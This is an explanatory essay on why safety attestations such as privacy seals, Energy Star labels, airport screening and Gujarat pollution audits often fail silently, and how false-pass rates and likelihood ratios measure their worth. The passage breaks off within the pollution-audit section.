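# Designing safety attestations that visibly fail when their underlying claim is false

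## What an attestation claims and when a pass is informative

A safety attestation is a statement, intended for others to rely on, that a named product, organisation or system meets a stated safety claim. Examples include fire door certificates, website privacy seals, the auditors' reports that companies show customers on how they guard data, and the accounts AI developers publish of the safety tests a new model has passed. These serve people who cannot check the claim themselves. Buyers do not test a fire door by burning it, and a hospital that buys a chatbot rarely employs anyone who could probe it for dangerous behaviour.

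How far such trust is reasonable depends on whether the certifier would have refused the certificate if the claim had been false, which the buyer usually cannot see. If the certifier would have issued it anyway, the buyer learns only that somebody paid for a certificate, and has no evidence about the door.

### Who attests, and what failure looks like

The issuer makes the attestation and may be a certifier, an auditor, or the product's own developer. The relying party acts on it and may be a buyer, a user, a regulator or a piece of software. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the certification trade's official vocabulary, reserves "certification" for statements by an independent third party and uses "declaration" when the provider vouches for its own product. Computer engineers use some of the same words differently. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the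 internet standards body IETF, the "Attester" is the machine under examination, which supplies evidence about itself, and a separate "Verifier" appraises that evidence for the relying party.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessor can decide that the subject has or has not shown that it meets the requirements, but an attestation is always a statement that it has. A negative decision produces no statement. To a buyer, a product that failed the assessment therefore looks the same as one that nobody submitted, because both lack the badge.

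A negative result is any refusal, qualification, withdrawal or lapse from which a reader could learn that the claim was not shown to hold. It is a visible failure only if the relying party sees it without depending on the issuer's goodwill. For example, if no inspector returns to renew the dated inspection certificate in a lift, any passenger can see that it has expired. In a silent failure, the claim is false but its attestation looks the same as one for a true claim.

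An attestation scheme that can produce only silent failures is close to what the security technologist Bruce Schneier in 2003 named "security theatre". Schneier's essay *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines this as measures that make people feel more secure without making them so, and gives the example of guards in office lobbies who check that each visitor has a photo ID, although terrorists have those too. (Tests with hidden weapons at airport checkpoints have since put numbers on the suspicion.)

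### What a pass is worth

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition for an informative seal from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write *t* for "the claim is true" and *s* for "the subject carries the seal". P(*t*) is the reader's confidence before seeing the seal, and P(*t* | *s*) the confidence afterwards:

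P(*t* | *s*) = P(*s* | *t*) P(*t*) / [ P(*s* | *t*) P(*t*) + P(*s* | not *t*) P(not *t*) ]

The seal raises confidence if P(*t* | *s*) is greater than P(*t*). Dividing both sides by P(*t*) leaves the requirement that P(*s* | *t*) be greater than the expression in square brackets. That expression is a weighted average of two pass rates, the rate for true claims and the rate for false ones. A number can exceed a weighted average of itself and another number only if it is the larger of the two. So the condition comes down to

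P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

or, in words, true claims must earn the seal more often than false ones do. Dividing the left side by the right gives the likelihood ratio of a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio, and a ratio of 1 leaves them where they were. The right-hand side on its own is the false-pass rate, the probability that the attestation is issued, or stays in force, although its claim is false.

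Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 products are safe and that every safe product gets the badge. Before checking for a badge, a buyer can be 90% confident that a given product is safe. How much a badge should raise that confidence depends on how many of the 100 unsafe products also get one.

| False-pass rate | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Badges issued | Badges on unsafe products | Chance that a badged product is safe |
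|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 980 | 80 | 91.8% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 940 | 40 | 95.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 905 | 5 | 99.4% |

An issuer with a false-pass rate of 80% can truthfully point to 20 correct refusals, but its badge lowers the buyer's risk by less than two percentage points, from a starting risk of one in ten. At a false-pass rate of 5%, the remaining risk is about one in 180.

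In this example, a refusal is far more informative than a badge. Every safe product passes, so a refusal proves that the product is unsafe, whatever the false-pass rate. The issuer knows about the refusals, but the buyer normally doesn't.

### Four points of escape

A false claim can get past the reader at any of four points:

1. The claim is too vague to be false. No test result would contradict "we take safety seriously".
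2. The claim is definite, but the test cannot detect the falsehood. An auditor who reads a company's written security policy will not find out that the staff ignore it.
3. The issuer detects the falsehood and does not report it, perhaps because the subject pays the bill.
4. The issuer reports it somewhere the relying party does not look, such as an appendix, or a register that nobody consults.

Vagueness has to come out before any arithmetic can start, because for a claim with no failing condition there is nothing to detect. For a claim specific enough to be false, the chance of a visible failure is a product:

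P(visible failure | claim false) = P(detection) × P(reporting, given detection) × P(notice, given reporting)

Suppose an issuer's tests catch 80% of false claims, the issuer reports half of what the tests catch, and its reports reach a quarter of the people relying on the badge. Someone relying on a false badge then has a 10% chance of learning about the problem (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). Perfect detection would raise that only to 12.5%, whereas getting every report to everyone relying on the badge would raise it to 40%. Assurance money tends to go into tests, but that is the right place for it only if reporting and notice already work.

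The product of the three steps' probabilities also affects how much a pass should raise a reader's confidence under Bayes' rule. If true claims never fail by mistake, a reader who starts at 90% and sees no sign of failure from this issuer can move only to 90.9%. If each step worked 95% of the time, one false claim in seven would still show no sign of failure, but the same reader could move to about 98%.

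The formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, since each factor is conditional on the one before. But the factors must all come from the same kind of case. An issuer may report 95% of its findings overall but very few of those that would ruin a large client, so a relying party worried about grave faults needs to use the reporting rate for grave faults in the formula.

Accountants have used a shorter version for decades. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, describes DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as one of the two most cited. DeAngelo defines it as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This definition multiplies detection by reporting but leaves out notice. The omission matters little for a listed company, whose auditor's opinion appears in the published accounts, but it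 matters a good deal for a badge on a web page.

### "Could fail" and "would probably fail"

Philosophers of science have long asked that claims be definite enough to be false. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. "Our model is aligned with human values" does badly by that standard, since people can argue indefinitely about what would refute it. A better claim is "The model complied with fewer than five of these 1,000 requests for malware", which anyone with the requests and access to the model can try to refute.

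However, an attestation can be falsifiable and still be nearly worthless, because falsifiability only requires that it could fail. If an issuer catches one false claim in a hundred, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, and the buyer who was 90% confident in the claim becomes 90.1% confident.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the stronger demand in detail. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) starts from a minimum that almost anyone would accept, which is that there is no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it might be false. Mayo calls results that fall short of this "bad evidence, no test", including results from methods that had little or no chance of finding a flaw. The full requirement is that the claim agrees with the data and, with high probability, would have agreed less well if it were false. Popper used the term "severity"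 first, but Mayo thinks he never worked the idea out adequately. Mayo's requirement depends on the method's capacity to find flaws, so an honest, hard-working auditor whose method is unlikely to find them does not meet it.

One of Mayo's examples comes from Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials in which a computer model would help to choose their chemotherapy. Such a model should be tested on data that was not used to build it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. With the other samples gone, the model was bound to pass. Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the test data separate from the data used to build the model, and found that the predictions did no better than chance. Medical journals were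 reluctant to publish this finding. The trials shut down only after it emerged that one of the developers had exaggerated the honours on his CV. In terms of the four escape points, the developers' own check had almost no power of detection, and when outsiders did detect the fault, hardly anyone who mattered took notice.

Mayo would object to Edelman's ratio as it stands. The likelihood ratio of a pass is a simple Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that such a ratio can strongly favour a claim that has barely been probed, and one of the two reasons applies directly to attestations. A tester who looks only at the data in hand gets the same ratio whether those data came from a single planned trial or from a search through many. Suppose a false claim has a 5% chance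 of passing one run of a test, and the developer may run the test ten times and publish the best result. The published run looks the same as an honest single run, but the chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. The pass therefore supports only about 96% confidence, rather than the 99.4% a buyer would infer from a single run.

Mayo's opponents in that debate, the statisticians and philosophers who favour Bayes factors, accept that their measure does not change with the sampling procedure and do not regard this as a fault. The dispute matters less to the reader of a certificate than to statisticians, because the reader's evidence is that the issuer published a pass. The probability of a published pass given a false claim already includes the reruns, so the likelihood ratio changes with cherry-picking. To calculate it, however, the reader needs to know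 how many runs there were.

The other reason is that a test can leave out alternatives. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor, but it barely tests the 90% figure. Similarly, an issuer who tries an AI model against last year's list of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) may show quite conclusively that the model doesn't fall for those prompts, but it could still be easy to misuse in many other ways.

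### TRUSTe's website seals

TRUSTe is one of the few issuers whose likelihood ratio has been measured by outsiders. It began in 1997 as a California non-profit that awarded privacy seals to websites for a fee, which later reached up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

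Edelman tested the seal against independent ratings of sites' trustworthiness from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in every sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each downloadable program on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. For roughly half a million of the most popular sites, Edelman matched these ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau.

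| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among the rest | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% | 2.4 |

The last column follows from Edelman's counts. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, against 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a ratio of 0.45. A visitor who knew only that a site was on the list should have put the chance that it was trustworthy at 97.5%. Seeing the TRUSTe seal should have lowered that to 94.6%.

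Lax checking alone can't push the ratio below 1, since an issuer who approved everybody would get a ratio of 1 if good and bad sites applied equally often. Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. Dubious sites have more to gain from looking respectable, so they apply more often. Suppose 1% of honest sites and 4% of dishonest ones apply, and the issuer passes 90% of the honest applicants and half of the dishonest. The seal then appears on 0.9% of honest sites and 2% of dishonest ones, a ratio of 0.45, the same as TRUSTe's. The seal is a mild warning even though the issuer rejects dishonest applicants more often than honest ones. TRUSTe's ratio likewise depends on both who applies and how well they are checked.

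The association persisted when Edelman controlled for traffic and for .com and .org addresses, so size and site type do not fully explain it. It was weaker but still present among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Edelman made this comparison because complicated sites have more ways to fail an automated test.

TRUSTe had trouble at all four escape points. Visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, but the rules mostly concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data. They set no limit on the volume of email and, at the time, none on bundled spyware, so a site could send its registrants hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal. To detect violations, TRUSTe relied on sites' self-certification and users' complaints. Its own fact sheet listed two revocations in ten years. Of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003, TRUSTe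 concluded that none required a change to a member's operations, privacy statement or privacy practices, and none led to a revocation or an on-site audit. Edelman attributes this to money, since the sites paid TRUSTe's fees and it earned nothing by refusing them. (A later experiment with pollution auditors in India tested the effect of ending that dependence.) Readers looking for evidence of problems would also have had difficulty finding it, because TRUSTe did not update its public list of complaint reports from June 2004 until the spring of 2006.

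TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study in a blog post, writing that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had first had to change its policies, practices or website. It said complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public termination of Gratis Internet. It described SiteAdvisor as a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said the tool sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy.

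The 12% is weak evidence of rigour unless we know which applicants fell out. Out of 100 applicants, 88 get the seal, and at Edelman's rate of 5.4% nearly five of those are bad. If the other 12 were all bad too, TRUSTe caught 12 of about 17 bad sites, or roughly 70%. If the 12 were honest sites that gave up on the paperwork, it caught none. The changes that TRUSTe required are a better argument for its rigour. An issuer that got every applicant to fix its problems could refuse nobody and still certify only true claims, so a low refusal rate alone is not proof of a bad scheme. A TRUSTe employee made a similar point in a comment under the post, saying that Edelman's job was to weed out bad actors and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. But if those changes had fixed the things visitors cared about, sites with the seal should have come out cleaner than the rest.

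TRUSTe's complaint about SiteAdvisor's criteria has some merit. SiteAdvisor measured spam, spyware and scams, and a site could do badly on all of them without breaking a TRUSTe rule. The 5.4% is therefore an estimate of how often the seal misled people who took it to mean "this site is safe to deal with", not of how often sites breached TRUSTe's standards. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the study discloses. The individual cases depend less on SiteAdvisor's criteria. Edelman points out in a reply, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, that Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, had held the seal for at least eight months. TRUSTe answered that another site Edelman named had never had a seal and was on the member list because of a database error. By Edelman's count, at least some such listings had stood for 17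 months or longer. New York's attorney general found that Gratis Internet, which TRUSTe had investigated and cleared in 2004, had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

BBBOnLine did better, and people in the industry credited its closer look at applicants. A site had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record on complaints, and meet some three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. But the likelihood ratio of 2.4 rests on only three bad sites, and the advantage was not statistically significant. Among the more complex sites the estimate was negative, also not significantly. The safest reading is that the stricter seal showed no measurable adverse selection, while TRUSTe's did. BBBOnLine did not do well as a business, however. It had issued 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and closed the privacy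 programme to newcomers around the time Edelman finished a draft of the study.

An uninformative seal can survive even though readers could learn to ignore it and sites could then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests two reasons. Some readers learn slowly and judge today's seal by the sites that carried it years ago, so dubious new members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. Other readers never learn, and if there are enough of them, the seal pays for itself. Old member lists are consistent with slow learning. None of the 61 sites with the seal in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but by January 2006 the share was 3.4% of 1,554. This comparison assumes that sites rated untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so. Firms can test the seal by showing it to some visitors, hiding it from others and comparing registrations. That experiment measures whether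 visitors believe the seal, which is all a paying site needs to know. TRUSTe's terms and conditions forbade users to rely on its certifications.

In November 2014, eight years after Edelman's first version, the FTC announced that TRUSTe had settled a narrower set of charges, that it had deceived consumers about its yearly reviews of companies with the seal. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), TRUSTe had said it recertified every participant annually, but it skipped the review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. It settled without admitting wrongdoing. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) reports chief executive Chris Babel's explanation that the missed reviews involved clients on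 multi-year contracts, and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year.

The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved that March, barred further misrepresentations and required TRUSTe to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. The complaint does not give the number of unreviewed companies that had broken TRUSTe's rules, so it provides no false-pass rate. According to the complaint, clients had to display a clickable seal that led to a page on TRUSTe's website with the company's name, the seals it held and a validity date for each. A visitor who checked that page still could not tell whether TRUSTe had reviewed the company that year.

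## Energy Star and airport screening: certifiers tested with known fakes

Edelman could measure TRUSTe's seal only because a software company had already rated half a million websites. For most attestations, nobody holds an independent list of which claims are true. Testers can get round this with a planted failure. They make up a subject that certainly violates the claim, submit it as though it were genuine, and see whether the issuer passes it. The share of fakes that pass is a direct estimate of the false-pass rate. (AI researchers do something similar with models that have deliberately planted flaws.)

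The method doesn't measure how often true claims pass, so an issuer that rejected every applicant would get a perfect score. It also doesn't show how many real applicants are dishonest, which was a large part of TRUSTe's problem. Still, a high false-pass rate is enough to discredit an attestation. True claims can't pass more than 100% of the time, so among applicants the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1 divided by the false-pass rate. For an issuer that passes three out of four fakes, the ratio is at most 1.33.

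### Energy Star's fictitious products

Energy Star is the US government's label for products that use less energy than ordinary models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the Department of Energy. By 2009 it covered more than 40,000 models, and the government was about to spend nearly $300 million on rebates for appliances that carried it.

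For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme called or visited them. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist, with invented efficiency figures that met the standard. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

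One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock. The application gave its model name as "Black Gold" and its height as 18 inches, about the size of a small generator, and described it as "surprisingly quiet". The application went through an online tool that automatically approved products unless their numbers looked odd. The clock's numbers looked plausible, and EPA officials agreed that probably nobody had read the description.

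Human reviewers did not always do better. The sham firm's website illustrated its room air cleaner with a photograph of a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials asked about the safety file number missing from the application and accepted an email saying that the product met the standard. They also questioned the firm's claim that its dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on their list, but approved the dehumidifier after the firm replied that the figure was correct.

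Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. What officials did about that requirement explains nearly all the results:

| How officials handled the application | Certified | Rejected | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside check required, and officials made it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outside check required, but officials took the firm's word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
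| Outside check required, no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. Reviewers contacted the laboratory that had supposedly tested the fan and learned that the laboratory had not done so. Every fake product that received a decision without such a check passed.

The false-pass rate depends on whether the three unanswered applications are counted. Those products never got a label, so a measure of the risk to buyers should count them as non-passes, which gives a rate of 15 out of 20, or 75%. A measure of how Energy Star decides should leave them out, which gives 15 out of 17, or 88%. Both samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 51% to 91% for the first rate and from 64% to 99% for the second.

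That still rules out a rigorous certifier. Even if only 51% of fakes passed, a pass could at most have doubled the odds that an applicant's claim was true. But 20 fakes are too few to distinguish a 60% false-pass rate from a 90% one. The intervals also assume a random sample, whereas the investigators chose products partly because they were eligible for tax credits and partly for the controls they expected to encounter, so neither figure is a good estimate for all 40,000 models.

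Officials objected that the programme had other controls once a product was on sale, including laboratory tests of high-volume products and complaints from competitors, some of whom tested each other's goods. GAO did not test these controls, and could hardly have done so with fake products that were never sold. The objection has some force, since the Department of Energy ordered LG to take the label off some of its refrigerators after competitors complained. That dispute was in court when the investigation ended. The 75% is therefore the rate at which fakes were approved on application, and the chance that a real product with a false claim would keep its label for years was presumably lower. It may not have been much lower, because the inspectors general of both agencies had found no robust programme for testing products already on the market.

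Unlike the investigators, real manufacturers also had to fear prosecution. Officials believed that a warning on the application forms about false statements deterred fraud, but only some of the forms carried it, and it cited the wrong title of the US Code.

The agencies reacted quickly. According to Wendt (2010), in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, they had stopped self-certification and automatic approval by 10 April, and then required a staff review and an independent laboratory's report for every product. They had been planning a move to independent testing since the previous December, so the fakes were not the only reason for the change. It is unclear whether anyone has since submitted a second batch of fakes, which would directly measure how much the reforms lowered the false-pass rate.

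Energy Star has survived an attempt to end it. Congress gave the programme dedicated funding in a budget that President Trump signed (Michigan Public, *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it*, 2026). In March 2026 the administration moved it to the Department of Energy (Bloomberg Government, *EPA's Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department*, 2026). Private bodies now do the efficiency testing required for the label (The Public's Radio, *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it*).

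### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

An airport screener who lets a passenger through in effect attests that the passenger carries no weapon or bomb, and everyone else on the plane relies on that. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees the screening. To test the screeners, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, occasionally sends people through with mock explosives and banned weapons.

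In 2015, undercover inspectors got through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 trials, a false-pass rate of 96% (95% confidence interval 88% to 99%). Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, got the trial count from officials who had been briefed on the classified results. Homeland Security responded by revising its screening procedures and retraining screeners across the country. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that checkpoints failed more than half the time when inspectors tested them again two years later. When the reporters asked their one unnamed source whether the rate was 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark".

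A November 2025 report on the most recent known round of tests found serious vulnerabilities, but no failure rate has become public. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes letters in which the inspector general complained that the department had restricted one key finding to 13 people. None of them were TSA leaders, so the people responsible for fixing the problem could not read about it. Five months after the report, the TSA had still not formally responded.

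Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's own covert testers submitted nine vulnerabilities, not all of them at checkpoints, to a central process for fixing them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that only one had been closed, two years after its submission and through a change of policy. In terms of the four escape points, the tests detected failures well enough, but the results often didn't reach anyone who could use them. Passengers, who rely on the screening, mostly know the results from leaks.

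In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), Schneier says he coined "security theatre" to describe the TSA. He thinks the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation also quoted in the article, rejects the label. Future attackers might bring guns or explosives instead of knives, and it is hard to count the attacks that screening deters. Price points out that hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, the year universal screening began, although Rahmanan adds that screening may not explain the whole drop.

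Tests with planted weapons can't settle this argument, because they measure detection and Price's case rests largely on deterrence. A checkpoint can deter people simply because they believe it works. But as an attestation, the 2015 checkpoint was nearly useless against the kind of attempt the inspectors made. Even if every harmless passenger got through, being cleared multiplied the odds that someone was harmless by only about 1.04. Schneier has long argued that screening need not catch every weapon to be useful, but still called the result bad in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*. Price reasonably wants more recent tests before anyone judges today's system, but the public would also have to see the results.

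### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports also continuously test screeners with simulated threats. Threat image projection software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. The inserted images also give screeners practice, since real weapons are rare and people tend to miss targets they hardly ever see.

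*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of projected threat images. Earlier studies had found detection rates between about 80% and 90%. The airport's false-pass rate was therefore 12%, compared with 96% in the American tests of 2015.

These figures come from different countries, but both could be true of a single airport. Image projection tests only whether a person looking at a screen notices the weapon. The software supplies a usable picture of it, so the test doesn't show whether the X-ray machine would have produced one. An inspector carrying a mock bomb tests the whole checkpoint, including the body scanner and the pat-down.

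Covert audits and image projection also differ in who runs them and how often. The inspector general, an outsider, runs the audits. Roth (2016), who then held the post, counted eight since 2004, or about one every 18 months. That is enough to expose a bad system but too few to track its performance from month to month. The people who run the screening also run image projection, which produces data continuously. At the European airport, the average weapon image came up about 375 times in a year. With that much data, managers can judge individual screeners. US airports check the scores monthly and retrain anyone below a target, and many European airports also make low scorers pass a test before they return to work.

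But a continuous measurement can stop without anyone noticing. Grover told the Senate in *Aviation Security* (2016) that nearly 14% of US airports had sent no image-projection results to headquarters in fiscal year 2013. In earlier years, some airports had switched the function off for long periods because it did not work with their new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

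### How planted failures mislead

A false-pass rate applies to real cases only if the fakes are about as hard to catch as real ones. John Pistole, who then ran the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that its covert testers were "super terrorists" who knew the procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real attacker. TSA's *News & Happenings* says that covert tests look for weak spots and do not measure how good its officers are. If so, a 96% failure rate is closer to the worst case than the average. But Techdirt's *TSA* quotes Roth's testimony that the inspector general's testers in 2015 had no "special knowledge or training" and that the results were consistent across every airport they tested.

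If fakes are easier or harder to catch than real false claims, the mismatch matters less when one knows which way it runs. An issuer that passes an easy fake will probably pass a harder one too, so certifying a petrol-powered alarm clock suggests that it would also certify refrigerators with slightly inflated figures. Catching an easy fake shows little. With hard fakes, only the catches are informative.

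Some of the projected images are too easy to spot, which makes the 88% hit rate for them less reassuring. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scene. The share was 65% for images that the software had placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those in bags. Screeners who learn to spot clumsy insertions could score well without getting better at finding weapons. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

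Tests also lose their value when the people being tested know about them. The TSA used to have local staff at each airport run covert tests on the screeners there. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse at most of these. Grover reported that the first results seemed to confirm officials' suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret.

The TSA redesigned the programme, but the gap remained. GAO compared the results of tests run by local teams with those run by visiting teams from headquarters, using about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. In each six-month period, the local teams recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints, and the difference exceeded the TSA's own tolerance. GAO's staff also watched some of the tests, and saw screeners pass every one run by local teams but fail many of those run by headquarters.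 At one airport the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, and at another a screener said that the testers always used the same bag. The TSA had been sending the local teams' figures to the White House budget office as a measure of how well screeners performed.

Another TSA office keeps its tests secret. Its inspectors tell the airport's security director only just before they start, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after one round because word spreads. They also decide before testing which results to exclude, so they can't discard inconvenient ones later.

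Even a secret, realistic test gives the issuer a reason to fix only the faults that the fakes exposed. The office that ran the headquarters and local teams chose what to plant mainly by professional judgement, without consulting the TSA's formal assessments of the most likely threats, so screeners could improve on its tests and stay weak where an attack was more likely. Energy Star's reforms have a similar limit. An independent laboratory will catch a manufacturer who invents efficiency figures, as GAO's sham firms did. But GAO also mentions earlier findings that manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. A refrigerator that saves power only during a test would get a genuine laboratory report, and none of the 20 fakes tested for that.

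## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Energy Star's reforms rely on independent laboratories, but a laboratory that depends on the manufacturer for its fees has a reason not to report bad results. Audit capture is an auditor's dependence on the party it audits, which biases its reports. It is hard to measure because the failures it causes produce no visible sign.

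Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured misreporting by pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat by sending a second team to take the same readings. They also tested a remedy in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution control board.

### Auditors hired by the plants

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat took the state government to court for failing to stop the dumping of industrial effluent into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the High Court responded by ordering polluting industries to submit audits by outside firms, in addition to the board's own inspections. (3ie funds evaluations of public programmes and helped to pay for this one.)

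Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate, and its reports on other plants could become void.

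None of these rules stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. Even the three-year limit only made a plant find another lenient auditor, and an auditor known for leniency could expect work elsewhere. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper measurements at a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

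Nobody involved thought the system worked. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to end the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, and lost.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

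1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat. The recheckers measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days later.
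4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the last audit season, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old system. The auditors had no warning that this could happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's view of them. About six months after the final audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants from both groups.

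Like planted failures, the rechecks tested whether auditors reported accurately, but with a second measurement supplying the true value. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme closer to a planted failure, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to change anything because pollution already varied so much from plant to plant and day to day.

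### How many violations passed

The difference was starkest for particulates, the fine solids and droplets in boiler smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the recheckers found that 59% did.

Under the old system, auditors reported 84.5% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, but recheckers found that only 55.7% were. The difference is the 29% of readings that falsely showed compliance. The false-pass rate is higher because it is the share of over-limit readings that auditors passed. Over-limit readings made up 44.3% of the total, so auditors passed at least 65% of them (28.8 divided by 44.3). The rate would be higher still if auditors had also reported some compliant readings as violations.

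The same calculation for both systems, using the paper's estimates, gives:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to recheckers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False-pass rate | at least 65% | at least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | at most 1.5 | at most 7.1 |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | at most 66% | at most 92% |

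Under the old system, a passing reading should have raised the board's confidence in a plant's compliance from 56% to 66% at best. For particulates, the false-pass rate was at least 88%, so a pass was almost no evidence of compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Honest readings could differ because audits and rechecks took place on different days, but chance alone should make the later reading lower about as often as higher. A more serious worry is that plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so even an honest auditor would record too little pollution. This is unlikely to explain much of the 29-percentage-point gap. Plants under the new system also knew the date, and they had more reason to clean up for it because their auditors were more likely to report what they measured, yet their gap was only about five points.

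### Readings just below the limit

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' particulate figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which looked suspicious even before anyone compared them with the rechecks. An auditor who wants a plant to pass without attracting attention would pick a number in that range.

Only 19% of the recheckers' readings fell in that range. More would have done so if the clustering had an innocent cause, such as plants spending just enough on pollution control to satisfy the law, or the government setting the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. The recheckers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so the invented data hid good performance as well as bad. An auditor who takes no sample can't know that a plant is exceptionally clean, and writing down a figure slightly under the limit costs less than sampling.

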